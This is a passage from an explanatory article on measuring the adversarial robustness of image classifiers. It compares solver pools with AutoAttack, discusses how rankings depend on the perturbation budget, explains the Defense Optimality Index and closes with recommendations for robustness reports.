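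Under ℓ∞, the norm of three of the four RobustBench tracks, their scores differ by less than one point on every held-out model and by at most 0.2 points on six of them. At the standard budget, AutoAttack did better by an average of 0.2 points, or two images in a thousand. It also used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image on average, but it would have to run again for every other budget.

Differences this small are hard to interpret because AutoAttack's curve is interpolated linearly between ten budgets. A straight line lies above the true curve where that curve is convex and below it where it is concave, so interpolation could have lowered or raised AutoAttack's score. The error may be as large as some of the ℓ∞ differences.

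The high scores are also relative to the paper's collection of solvers, because the best curve in the formula comes from running every solver in it for the full 1,000 queries. A score of 99.57% therefore means that 12,000 well-chosen queries do almost as well as the whole collection, which could still be far from the true minimum. This choice of best curve doesn't favour the pool over AutoAttack on any one model, because both scores have the same denominator. But the greedy algorithm chose the pool to maximise this score, while AutoAttack was designed for a single budget.

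The pools worked about as well on the held-out models as on the 17 used for construction, with average scores never more than 0.4 points apart. This is encouraging, but the two groups are closely related, since nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same papers or model collections as one of the 17. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pools cannot faithfully test defences with masked gradients, because all the solvers rely on gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use them.

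The smaller pools let a user stop early. Suppose an established model has a curve from 12,000 queries, and after only 4,000 queries a new model's curve is lower at every budget. More queries can only lower the new curve further, so Scionis and colleagues would reject the new model then. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because a better solver might lower the established model's curve even more.

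### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at each of the ten budgets to see how much a ranking depends on the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. The same solvers produced every ranking, so a change of solver cannot explain these moves.

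Two of the CIFAR-10 models, C19 and C9, show how this happens. C19 was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 has a robust accuracy of 71.1% and C9 has 58.9%. At larger budgets the curves cross, and C9 is more robust.

Some changes of rank are less important, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unperturbed images. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order above the standard budget, so most changes under that norm must occur below it.

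### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose to rank models by a single number that doesn't depend on a chosen budget, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest radius that any of the models has, using the 12,000-query pool to find the radii. These largest radii describe an imaginary model that combines the strengths of all the real ones. The index is

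DOI = (area under the model's robustness curve) / (area under the imaginary model's curve)

As with the optimality score, each area is an average radius (a misclassified image counts as 0). Here are two models and three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average radius | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Model Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
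| Imaginary model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 1 |

Models P and Q have the same DOI, but at a budget of 0.3, P gets all three images right and Q gets only one. At 0.8, P gets none right and Q still gets one. Q's score comes from a single image with a large radius, which doesn't help someone worried about small perturbations.

The average gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest radius of the imaginary model, including budgets that may be too large to matter in practice. In the earlier example, C9 has a slightly higher DOI than C19 under ℓ2 (60.4% against 59.5%), although it is 12 points behind at the standard budget. C6 has the highest DOI under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, at 87.7%, about four points above the next highest, C4 and C19. At 8/255, however, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.5%, compared with 67.8% for each of them. Scionis and colleagues advise users to look at the part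 of the curve that matters for their purpose.

The DOI uses the same denominator for every model, so adding a new model can change the scores but not the order of the existing models, provided the solvers find a perturbation for every image. The order also hardly changed between the 4,000-query and 12,000-query pools.

A separate DOI for each norm also shows how much a model's rank depends on the norm. C6 ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. C8, which was trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranks in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 16th under ℓ∞. RobustBench would show little of this, because it has no track for ℓ0 or ℓ1.

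### Radius or fixed budget?

Liang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure radii instead of robust accuracy at one budget. They consider the radius more reliable because tied solutions of the minimum-perturbation problem all have the same size. They also see no rigorous justification for the customary budgets. Croce and colleagues say the budgets are small enough to keep an image's true label the same, but Liang and colleagues reply that this reasoning would support other values too. A radius also shows which images are easiest to attack, while a fixed budget of 0.5 treats radii of 0.05 and 0.49 alike.

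The point about ties holds only for exact solutions. In practice, solvers can stop at different local minima and return different radii, as FAB and PWCF did on some images in Liang and colleagues' comparison.

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is less sensitive to some solver errors than the radii are. Suppose an image has a true radius of 0.30 and a solver returns 0.36. The radius is 20% too large, but the image is still correctly counted as non-robust at a budget of 0.5. The error changes that result only at budgets between 0.30 and 0.36. If most of a network's radii are far from the chosen budget, robust accuracy can therefore be nearly exact even if the solver's radii are not.

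If an application limits how much an attacker can change an input, it makes sense to use every query to measure robust accuracy at that limit. If the budget is only a convention, radii are more useful, because anyone can calculate robust accuracy at any budget from them. The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest that measuring radii loses little accuracy at the standard budget under ℓ∞, and none under ℓ2.

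A researcher can also combine the two by running minimum-perturbation solvers to get the curve, then running AutoAttack at the budget they intend to quote. Each AutoAttack success proves that the image's radius is no larger than the budget, so it can correct the curve as well as the figure quoted at that budget.

### What a robustness report should state

Other researchers can judge a robustness figure, and improve on it, only if they know how the search worked. A useful report would state the following:

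- The problem, the norm and any fixed budget. Radii and verdicts answer different questions, and results under one norm say little about another.
- Each solver, with the library and version of the code. Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm.
- The losses, and how the researchers chose target classes. Changing APGD's loss can turn a robust accuracy of nearly 90% into 0%, as on model A.
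- The number of queries per image, counting forward and backward passes and any queries used for tuning.
- The number of restarts and the random seeds.
- The smallest radius found for each image across all the solvers, with a way to identify the image. Others can then add a solver without rerunning the rest.
- The whole robustness curve, with any standard budget marked on it.
- How much the last solver added to the pool lowered the curve.

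The last item comes closest to showing that the search is complete. In Liang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test under ℓ2, a second APGD run with a different loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.58 points, and the two PWCF runs then lowered it by only another 0.40 points. A small final gain is weak evidence, though, if the last solver is too similar to the others to succeed where they failed.
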